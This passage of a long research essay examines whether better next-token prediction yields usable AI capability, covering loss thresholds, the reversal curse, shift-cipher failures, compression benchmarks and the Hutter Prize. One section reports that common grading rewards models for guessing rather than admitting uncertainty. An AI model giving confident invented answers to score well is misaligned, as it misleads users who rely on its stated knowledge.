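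Other researchers had argued that such sudden gains come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. A model might steadily raise the probability of the correct answer for a long time before that answer overtakes the alternatives. Du and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability the models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and C-Eval, and found the same threshold.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models. The models learned to predict sequences of numbers and to resume a sequence they had seen earlier in their context. The paper reports that larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples, but that all sizes acquired it at about the same loss, except the smallest, which acquired it at a slightly higher loss.

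These thresholds help the sufficiency argument because they tie abilities to loss rather than to model size, but they also make the argument harder to use for forecasting. Before the loss reached 2.2, a developer could not have inferred from MMLU scores where the threshold lay, or that there was one. Huang and colleagues warn that their straight line may not hold for models that have not yet acquired the abilities in question.

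### When the training data differ

Du and colleagues kept the training data fixed, and their result depends on it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined how the loss on one kind of text relates to the loss on a test, for models with many different designs and training settings. In nearly all cases the relation was

$$L_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}$$

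where each $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches with ever more training, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Changing the design or the training settings left a model on much the same curve, whereas changing the pretraining data moved it to a different one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the link between loss and ability "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and reports that it survives changes of scale, design and even tokenizer, provided that the pretraining data stay the same.

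In Huang and colleagues' results, models trained on different data can compress code almost equally well and still score very differently on programming tests. StarCoderBase and Qwen-72B use 0.255 and 0.256 bits per character on Python code, but their average programming scores are 33.8 and 44.7. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Code Llama 7B, which are about the same size and differ by only 0.006 bits per character, score 46.6 and 32.7. If these gaps come from the data, some training text improves a model's performance on the tasks people care about more than other text that lowers the loss just as much.

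A developer comparing two training corpora must also choose which text to measure the loss on, and that choice can change which corpus looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier results for models trained on either C4, a collection of web pages, or RedPajama, a more varied collection. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on web pages, the two groups of models followed the same curve. When they plotted the scores against loss on programming languages, the models trained on C4 looked much better, because they reached the same scores with a worse loss. This would make sense if C4 contains little code, since a model doesn't need to predict code to do well on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice of text reversed which corpus looked better.

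### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues looked at how scores on 46 tasks changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

These results seem to contradict those of Huang and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged several benchmarks in each area, which cancels much of the noise, and they used only well-trained models. Some of the irregular results also depend on experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that offered the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models differed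 too little in loss, while a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues describe their finding as one about current practice, which better methods might change. For now, falling loss is a better guide to a model's average score than to whether it will improve at a particular task.

Changing the length of the training passages can improve a model's loss while lowering its scores. This happened between about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens in the small models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on books. They point out a similar pattern in much larger models. Microsoft's Phi-3 comes in versions that can read 4,000 or 128,000 tokens, and the long version does worse across benchmarks even though it trained on more data. The same holds for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.

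A second experiment suggests that models trained with relevant documents learn to rely on them more than on what they know. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents placed before each question. In some runs, all eight came from the question's own field, and in others none did. Models trained with relevant documents did better when given helpful documents at test time, but worse when given none or ones that supported a wrong answer.

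Pretraining for longer can also hurt performance, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a 2025 paper by Jacob Springer and colleagues. They gave the same instruction training to two versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The version with more pretraining then scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They traced this to the model's parameters, which became more sensitive to change as pretraining went on, so instruction training did more damage to what the model had already learned.

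This experiment bears directly on the weak reading of the sufficiency argument, which holds that a model that predicts better is a better starting point for later training. The version with more pretraining performed worse after tuning. But the case is extreme, since both versions had seen around a hundred times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite found the opposite in mathematics, where the LLaMA models with lower pretraining loss also did better after fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether more pretraining also makes larger models worse after tuning at the amounts developers now use.

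### Measuring whole systems in bits

Many people now use language models as parts of larger systems that can search for documents, run programs and check their own work. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose measuring these systems in bits too. The sender and receiver share the whole system, including its tools, and the sender transmits only what the receiver's copy could not work out for itself. The value of a tool is the average number of bits it saves:

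$$\Delta = \text{bits needed without the tool} - \text{bits needed with it}$$

In the simplest test, a small language model compressed English text in which every line was written backwards. It needed 2.88 bits per byte, but only 0.74 when the sender and receiver shared a program that turned the lines around. The value of that program was therefore 2.14 bits per byte. Other tools also shortened the messages:

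| Task | Tool | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games written as text | Program that lists the legal moves | 9.8 per move | 6.5 per move |
| Filling in hidden parts of proteins | Template from a related protein | 201 per protein | 117 per protein |
| Answering questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

Many tasks have more than one acceptable result, so reproducing a particular answer word for word would waste bits. Qin and Zhang avoid this by using the seed, the starting number that determines all of a program's random choices. The sender tries, say, 32 seeds, finds one that makes the system produce an acceptable result, and sends its position in the list, which takes five bits. If none of the seeds works, the sender has to encode a full answer exactly.

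They applied this method to designing proteins that belong to a given family. When the system was given the reason a checking program had rejected a design and could repair it, the success rate rose from 68% to 98%, and the average message shrank from 403 bits to 28. Most of that reduction comes from having fewer failures. A success takes about six bits, including one to identify the sender's method, and the averages imply that a failure takes more than a thousand.

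A measure in bits can detect progress that a success rate misses. If one system would succeed once in $2^{100}$ attempts and another once in $2^{10}$, a few dozen trials would probably show no successes for either, but the second needs 90 fewer bits to succeed. On tasks too hard for today's systems, measuring in bits could show which changes help.

However, the measure leaves out the size of whatever the sender and receiver share, which matters more for a system with tools than for a bare model. A retriever whose documents contain the answers saves 18 bits per question, but much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the documents. A system with a file of all the answers would score best. Qin and Zhang accept that their numbers make sense only relative to a fixed task, set of tools and budget. They did not test whether systems that need fewer bits on one set of tasks succeed more often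 on others, which Huang and colleagues did test for base models. Most of Qin and Zhang's experiments used only about a hundred examples, and they warn against extrapolating the results to deployed systems.

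## From predicting well to being able to do things

Better predictors usually score better on tests, but the last premise of the sufficiency argument is the stronger claim that people can apply what a model tracks across tasks. Whether they can depends on what counts as having an ability. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model is given an encyclopedia article about the band, cut off just before the club's name, and continues it with "Boardwalk". The fact is present in the model's predictions, but the model may still fail when a user asks, without the article, which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. If it answers correctly after writing out some intermediate steps, or after further training, the knowledge was there and could be drawn out. Usable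 general capability requires more than either of these, because the model would have to succeed reliably on varied and unfamiliar tasks when asked.

A low loss is direct evidence only of what is in a model's predictions. There are at least three known ways a model can predict text very well and still fall short of usable capability.

### Common tasks and rare ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Other shifts are rare, though they are just as easy to undo, and a person who can decode one can decode them all. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would not decode all shifts equally well. They reasoned that training on internet text should make a model better at tasks that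 appear often in such text, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the input fully determines the answer.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. Given a sentence in rot-13, GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12 instead of 13, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." To vary how likely an answer was, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to make the least likely versions.

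| Task for GPT-4 | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51%, when the answer is a likely sentence | 13%, when it is an unlikely one |
| Reversing the order of words | 97%, when the answer is a likely sentence | 53%, when it is an unlikely one |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42%, in the most common variant | 23%, in a rare variant |
| Encoding in rot-13 | 21%, when the original is a likely sentence | 11%, when it is an unlikely one |

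The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the errors on the ciphers. GPT-4 doesn't see individual letters, but it spelled 99.9% of a thousand words correctly when asked, so it had the information about letters that the ciphers require.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. When a model is unsure of an answer, it should multiply how well each candidate fits the input by how common the candidate is in general. Suppose the model's imperfect decoding makes the true sentence fit the cipher ten times better than a false one, but the false one is a hundred times more common in ordinary text. The model should then give the false sentence ten times the probability of the true one. This lowers the average loss of a predictor that decodes imperfectly. The best possible predictor would not need it, because the cipher determines the answer. But scrambled sentences in unusual ciphers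 are so rare that a model can keep failing on them with almost no effect on its loss.

The researchers claim only that such tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They used the simplest prompts and expected step-by-step prompting to raise the scores. A year later they tested o1, the first OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and most of the difference between common and rare versions of a task disappeared (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second, though the second version took many more tokens.

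Some of this was a ceiling effect. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with the letter *i*, o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers also still depended on how likely the answer was, from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. They tested a preview version from September 2024, and far stronger models have come out since, so the direction of the change matters more here than the exact scores. Training on something other than prediction removed much of a weakness that remained after training on prediction. We would expect this under the weak reading of the sufficiency argument but not under the strong one.

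### Facts that run in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often could not make this kind of reversal. The researchers invented thirty celebrities, wrote thirty paraphrases of a fact about each, and trained GPT-3 further on the sentences. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it did so 0% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set.

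Larger models, more data and more paraphrases did not help. Adding other facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, did not help either. A model could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so it did not lack the logic. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one right answer in ten tries as a success.

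The training objective helps explain this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence like "A is B" trains a next-token predictor to produce B after A, but gives it no direct practice at producing A after B. The best possible predictor would still learn something about the reverse, because people often state a fact in both orders, so seeing one makes the other more likely. Real models evidently did not learn this regularity for individual facts, although it holds throughout their training text.

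More text alone does not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even after trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, which describes how a few items in a language are extremely common and most are rare. Many facts therefore appear only a few times, often in one order. The researchers trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. But such training may only teach the model two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied related methods that train a model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They found that these methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the missing entity, and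 that the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

By 2026 the reversal curse had weakened in the leading models but not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each in the order of the original article and in reverse. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones without any intermediate steps. When the researchers let it reason first, the gap narrowed from nine points to two. On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models, so the models had the link between the two names in both directions, and the difficulty was in producing the missing name.

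These are real-world facts, though, and a frontier model's training data may include many of them in both orders. Testing a model on facts it has seen in only one order requires new facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After it had learned the new facts, they used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about what it had stored, rewarding correct answers. The model became good at combining facts. If it had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could infer that dogs are warm-blooded about as well as when it had all the facts in its prompt. On pure reversals it did much worse than with the facts in its prompt. Its best method was to propose a name, recall what it had learned about that name, and check whether it matched the description, but it often got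 the check wrong.

Proponents can fairly say that better training has reduced a near-total failure on well-known facts to a small one. But the experiments with new facts show that the failure remains when a model first learns a fact.

### Why a calibrated predictor must sometimes state falsehoods

Unlike the reversal curse, which is a departure from ideal prediction, made-up facts can come from predicting well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that a base model will make errors like this even if every statement in its training text is true.

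The argument depends on calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. The kind of calibration used here concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above a chosen threshold. The miscalibration, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that these statements make up. If the shares differed, the training software could lower the loss by scaling all of those probabilities up or down together, so a model trained to low loss should have a small $\delta$.

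They then show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of plausible false statements and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of true ones. The model can be used as a test that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Suppose we run this test on an even mixture of true statements from the training text and false ones chosen at random, and it wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 30% of the true ones. Its overall error rate is then 20%.

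- Every false statement it accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A tenth of all the false statements together therefore have a probability of more than 10%, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time.
- The statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, they also make up about 30% of its output. True statements can account for little of that, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 30% is false.

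The model thus writes falsehoods about 40% of the time, twice the error rate of the test. In general,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\,(\text{error rate of the test}) - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Birthdays show why the test must produce errors. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model can give a birthday reliably only if it appears in the training corpus. For an obscure person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, which makes $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ small. The researchers use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the corpus. If 20% of the birthday statements in the corpus concern someone whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further such statements would concern someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A base model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models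 Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this result that did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know".

This explains how a model can write excellent prose and still invent facts. Nobody can spot a false birthday by its style, and a checker would need a memory as large as the one the model lacks to recognise it. Cao and Vempala's theorem about checkers therefore doesn't protect against such errors, because it covers only small checkers. Each unknown birthday adds a few unavoidable bits to the loss, but a user who asks for the date gets a definite answer that is almost certainly wrong.

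Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect predictor of error-free text would make no errors, though it would need an impossible amount of data. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it would predict text poorly. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and a test of GPT-4 found that reinforcement learning had made its probabilities less calibrated than the base version's.

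"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations survive later training because of how people grade models. Nine of the ten popular evaluations it examines mark each answer simply right or wrong, and none gives full credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher than one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposes telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence required. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering and does better to abstain. That seems a sensible reform. The argument also means that a model's willingness to admit uncertainty, which is part of its usable capability, depends on grading choices that are unrelated to how well it predicts text.

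### What Sutskever changed his mind about

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever, the best-known advocate of the sufficiency argument, described a gap between what models seem to know and what they can do. He said that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. In his programming example, a user asks the model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

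Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with particular tests in mind, because they want a new model to do well on them, and that the models then generalise poorly from those tasks. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like a more extreme version of the first.

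Patel suggested that pretraining might resemble the first student's 10,000 hours of practice, except that the practice is already in the data, and that it might generalise no better than reinforcement learning does. Sutskever did not say whether he agreed. He said pretraining has the advantages of a great deal of data and no need to decide what to include, but that it is hard to tell how a model relies on that data. A model may make a mistake because the training text happened to offer too little support on that point. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

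He had already raised the finite supply of data and the risk of unreliability in his March 2023 interview with Patel, but there he called a disappointing economic impact unlikely. He compared the models with a self-driving Tesla, which appears to do everything but still needs a lot of work to become dependable. He expected better base models and dedicated training to overcome their weakness at multi-step reasoning. In 2025 he called poor generalisation the most fundamental problem and said that nobody yet knew how to build a system without it. He no longer described the weakness as something that more work of the same kind would fix.

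He also changed his account of the goal. He said pretraining had encouraged people to imagine a finished mind that can do everything, because more pretraining made a model better at everything more or less uniformly. But humans know little at first and learn on the job, and he now hoped to build something like a very able fifteen-year-old who could learn any profession.

He did not withdraw the claim that excellent prediction would require understanding. He still described text as people's projection of the world, and he allowed that a model might pick up something equivalent to the emotions that guide human decisions if developers could get *everything* out of pretraining. But he lost confidence that more scale would get near enough to that, and that what a model has learned will carry over to new tasks.

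There is reason to be cautious about his testimony, which rests on everyday experience and analogy. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, whose strategy depends on finding a different method. And he was describing the models of 2025. AGI Friday compared Claude Fable 5 with a junior developer the following summer, and if that comparison is even roughly right, recurring bugs are no longer typical. But the interview shows that someone can fully accept the argument about the best predictor and still expect existing methods to fall short.

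### What recent progress can show

The biggest pretraining runs do not always produce the strongest systems, which suggests that better prediction is not the main source of new ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scaled up pretraining well beyond GPT-4. GPT-5, released six months later, was more capable, yet Epoch judged that it had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Part of the difference was reinforcement learning on reasoning, which GPT-5 had and GPT-4.5 largely lacked.

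This shows that in 2025 a developer could gain more by spending on later training than by making the predictor larger, not that scaling up pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4, and OpenAI may also have used better data or methods for GPT-5's pretraining. In the interview, Sutskever repeated online claims that companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The strong systems of 2026 all combine pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, so their achievements are evidence for the weak reading of the sufficiency argument, in which prediction supplies material that other training makes usable. They are only indirect evidence for the strong reading, because nobody can tell from the finished system how much a base model of the same quality could have done with a good prompt.

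Reliability also needs a measure of its own. The research organisation METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people on. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five, and the ratio between the two says something about dependability. Suppose a system made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would be

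$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times $H$. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3.2 hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes.

For the leading models of 2025, METR's 80% horizons were less than a third as long as the 50% ones. These models must have failed at a fair number of short tasks as well as long ones. That pattern fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that a model's success depends on which version of a task it is given better than it fits steady, random slips. A developer who needs a dependable system should therefore plan around the 80% figure or something stricter, though the 50% figure gets most of the attention.

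### Does later training only draw out what is already there?

A defender of the strong reading can reply that reinforcement learning adds little of its own, because pretraining has already put the knowledge and skills into the network and later training only makes them accessible. Sutskever told Huang something close to this in 2023.

For facts, Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence that the reply is right. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it in more than half of eight attempts in at least one of two situations that resembled pretraining. In one, the model read the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and continued it. In the other, it read the same passage and then answered a question. They counted the fact as *known* only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse, each more than half the time.

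GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored. The difference between these two groups should have been smaller if reasoning mostly worked by deriving or guessing answers. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from little-visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones.

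The same results count against the strong reading, because the models had stored a lot of knowledge that a user could not get by simply asking. Making the models larger did not reliably fix this. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had stored but could not recall rose as high as 40%. All the models had gone through post-training, so the study doesn't show how a pure base model would have done. The facts were also simple, such as where a band first played, which is a different kind of knowledge from how to carry out a week of research.

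The evidence about skills is more ambiguous. After Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini to reason over one set of new facts, it reasoned roughly as well over a second set that they had not used in that training. Models that had instead learned ready-made deductions about the first set did not improve on the second. The training had evidently taught a general way of searching memory. It is hard to say whether this ability was new or one the model already had, especially since Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason at length before the experiment and a more capable model had supplied the first examples.

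Whether training drew out an ability the base model already had is easier to judge from how often the model would have succeeded without it. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to nine in ten, it is fair to say the ability was already there. But even a very weak model gives every possible answer some tiny probability. Suppose the base model would have succeeded once in $10^{30}$ attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward, and developers got it there by rewarding success on easier problems first. Saying that training drew out the ability would then be uninformative, because the same could be said of any text. The claim is informative only if its defenders state how rare a success can be before it stops counting.

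## Compression as a definition of intelligence

Some computer scientists have argued for nearly thirty years that good compression is intelligence, or at least that the size of a compressed file can serve as a test of intelligence. If good compression is intelligence, there is no gap between predicting well and being intelligent. Anyone who accepts this needs little more than the claim that scaling makes models better compressors to argue that predicting text well enough is sufficient for intelligence, because the rest follows by definition.

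### A Turing test measured in bytes

A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed using a compression ratio as the test instead. He argued that answering the question "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge of the world as predicting what comes after "Roses are".

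The general argument is short. Let $L(x)$ be the true probability that people would write the text $x$. A machine that knew $L$ could reply to a question $Q$ by giving each possible answer $A$ the probability

$$P(A \mid Q) = \frac{L(QA)}{L(Q)}$$

and drawing one at random. Its replies would have the same odds as people's, so no judge could do better than guess. The converse fails, because a person passes the test without knowing the odds of everything that everyone else might write. Mahoney concluded that optimal text compression is a harder problem than the imitation game. Ten years later, Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, called modelling text "AI-hard" and repeated that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing Turing's test.

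Real compressors are not ideal, so the test needed a pass mark. Experiments by Shannon and later by Thomas Cover and Roger King had put an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character on the entropy of English, and in 1999 no program had reached it. In July 2007 *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, a Slashdot post by Baldrson, announced that a program had compressed 100 million bytes of Wikipedia to 1.319 bits per character, almost "the threshold for artificial intelligence". In May 2009 a program called decomp8 compressed the same file to 1.278 bits per character, although it couldn't answer a question such as what roses are.

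This is a problem for the pass mark more than for the argument about ideal compression. Shannon's subject guessed plain prose in an alphabet of 27 symbols, while the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup that is easy to predict. But choosing a better mark is hard because nobody knows the entropy of the text. Mahoney's *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a web page about his doctoral work, estimates that solving AI would take between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ characters of training text. Chinchilla's training text was over 500 times the larger figure.

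### Finding the shortest rule

Around the same time, the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built intelligence tests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The test-taker continues a series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. Many rules fit any finite series, so a fair question needs one rule that is clearly simpler than the others, and the complexity of that rule sets the difficulty. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Hernández-Orallo used a computable variant, due to Leonid Levin, that also counts running time. The questions resemble those in an IQ test, but their difficulty is calculated with a formula rather than from how many people get them right.

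The idea has some experimental support. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tests a program called CompressARC on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver is given a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. CompressARC starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and adjusts it to describe that one puzzle, with the answer missing, in as few bits as possible. These bits encode the network's random input and the corrections needed to reproduce the known grids exactly. The program's answer is the network's output for the missing grid.

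CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A more ordinary network, which also learned only from the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%. Finding a short description therefore helped even with almost no data. However, much of the success came from Liao and Gu's design. They built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve the design. The count of bits does not include the knowledge they put in.

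### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his theory of ideal agents, has paid people to compress Wikipedia since 2006. The contest originally used the 100 million bytes that decomp8 compressed. In February 2020, Hutter raised the fund to 500,000 euros and moved the contest to enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same snapshot, which is about as much as a person can read in a lifetime (Bowery, 2020, *Hutter Prize Goes Big*).

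The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive, which has to unpack itself into an exact copy of enwik9. Under the Hutter Prize rules, each program may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, no graphics processor, and no outside data. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and comes to about 49 hours on one of the contest's test computers. If $L$ is the old record and $S$ the new total, the winner receives

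$$500{,}000 \times \frac{L-S}{L}$$

euros, provided the improvement is at least 1%.

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes in June 2026, or about 0.89 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. The compressor accounts for 441,463 of those bytes (Bowery, 2024, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*). Their entry improved on the previous record by 1.59% and won 7,950 euros, and all the awards since 2006 total about 38,000 euros. The record may not last much longer, since Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries.

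The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, uses a passage about web markup with twelve words missing to explain why compressing Wikipedia should take intelligence. Someone who knows no English could guess that the two gaps before "documents" are HTML and XML, because those words come before "documents" earlier in the passage. A reader of English could fill in "two" in "there are ___ types" because a list of two follows. Only someone who knows markup languages would get "attribute values". The more a reader understands, the more words the text can leave out without losing information.

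The example shows that understanding helps compression, but not that every gain in compression comes from understanding. According to the code page for *fx2-cmix*, the changes behind the current record include some language processing, a new way of replacing words from a dictionary, a transformation specific to Wikipedia's format and a better order for the articles. Putting similar articles next to each other makes the compressed file smaller, but it's hard to see that as progress towards machine intelligence.

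### Why large language models cannot win it

Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its size, or 83 million bytes, far below the record. But a winning entry must total less than 109,685,197 bytes including the program and its weights, which would leave under 27 million bytes for them. That is room for about 13 million parameters at two bytes each, and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Its weights also wouldn't fit into 10 gigabytes of memory. Even a small language model would be too slow, because a billion characters make about 250 million tokens, and processing them in 49 hours would take more than 1,400 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

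These restrictions are deliberate. Counting the weights removes the benefit of memorising the file. According to Bowery, the contest is also meant to stay open to skilled people with little money.

An entrant can avoid adding weights to the total size by submitting an online compressor such as NNCP, which starts untrained. NNCP leads Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* with a total of 107,261,318 bytes, about 3% below the prize record. The benchmark ranks programs on the same file by total size and ignores time and memory. The runner-up, a version of cmix, took about 173 hours and 31 gigabytes of memory. Entrants who use a pretrained network have to keep it tiny. *cmix-obias*, a later entry that builds on the record holder's code, includes one with 23,002 bytes of weights, or about 11,500 parameters.

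Compression on these terms can't be a measure of intelligence, because it ranks fx2-cmix far above Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla can answer questions about most of what Wikipedia covers and fx2-cmix can't answer any. By this count, Chinchilla makes the file 140 times larger. A defender of the prize can reply that one gigabyte is too little text to justify a large model, and the Hutter Prize page says that larger collections of text may be the solution. This reply keeps the principle, but the ranking then depends on the size of the file. A definition of intelligence that gives opposite rankings for a gigabyte and for ten terabytes needs some reason for choosing one of them.

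### Prediction plus planning

*Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006), an internet forum post, quotes Mahoney's reason for its title, which is that Hutter had proved in 2000 that finding the optimal behaviour of a rational agent is equivalent to compressing its observations. Hutter's own definition is less sweeping. The Hutter Prize page informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and names two ingredients, compression and utility maximisation, which means choosing actions for their results.

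In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this into a formula. An agent interacts with an environment by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. Write $\pi$ for the agent's way of choosing actions, $\mu$ for an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ for the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

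$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the sum covers every computable environment and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Simple environments thus count for more, just as short programs do in universal induction.

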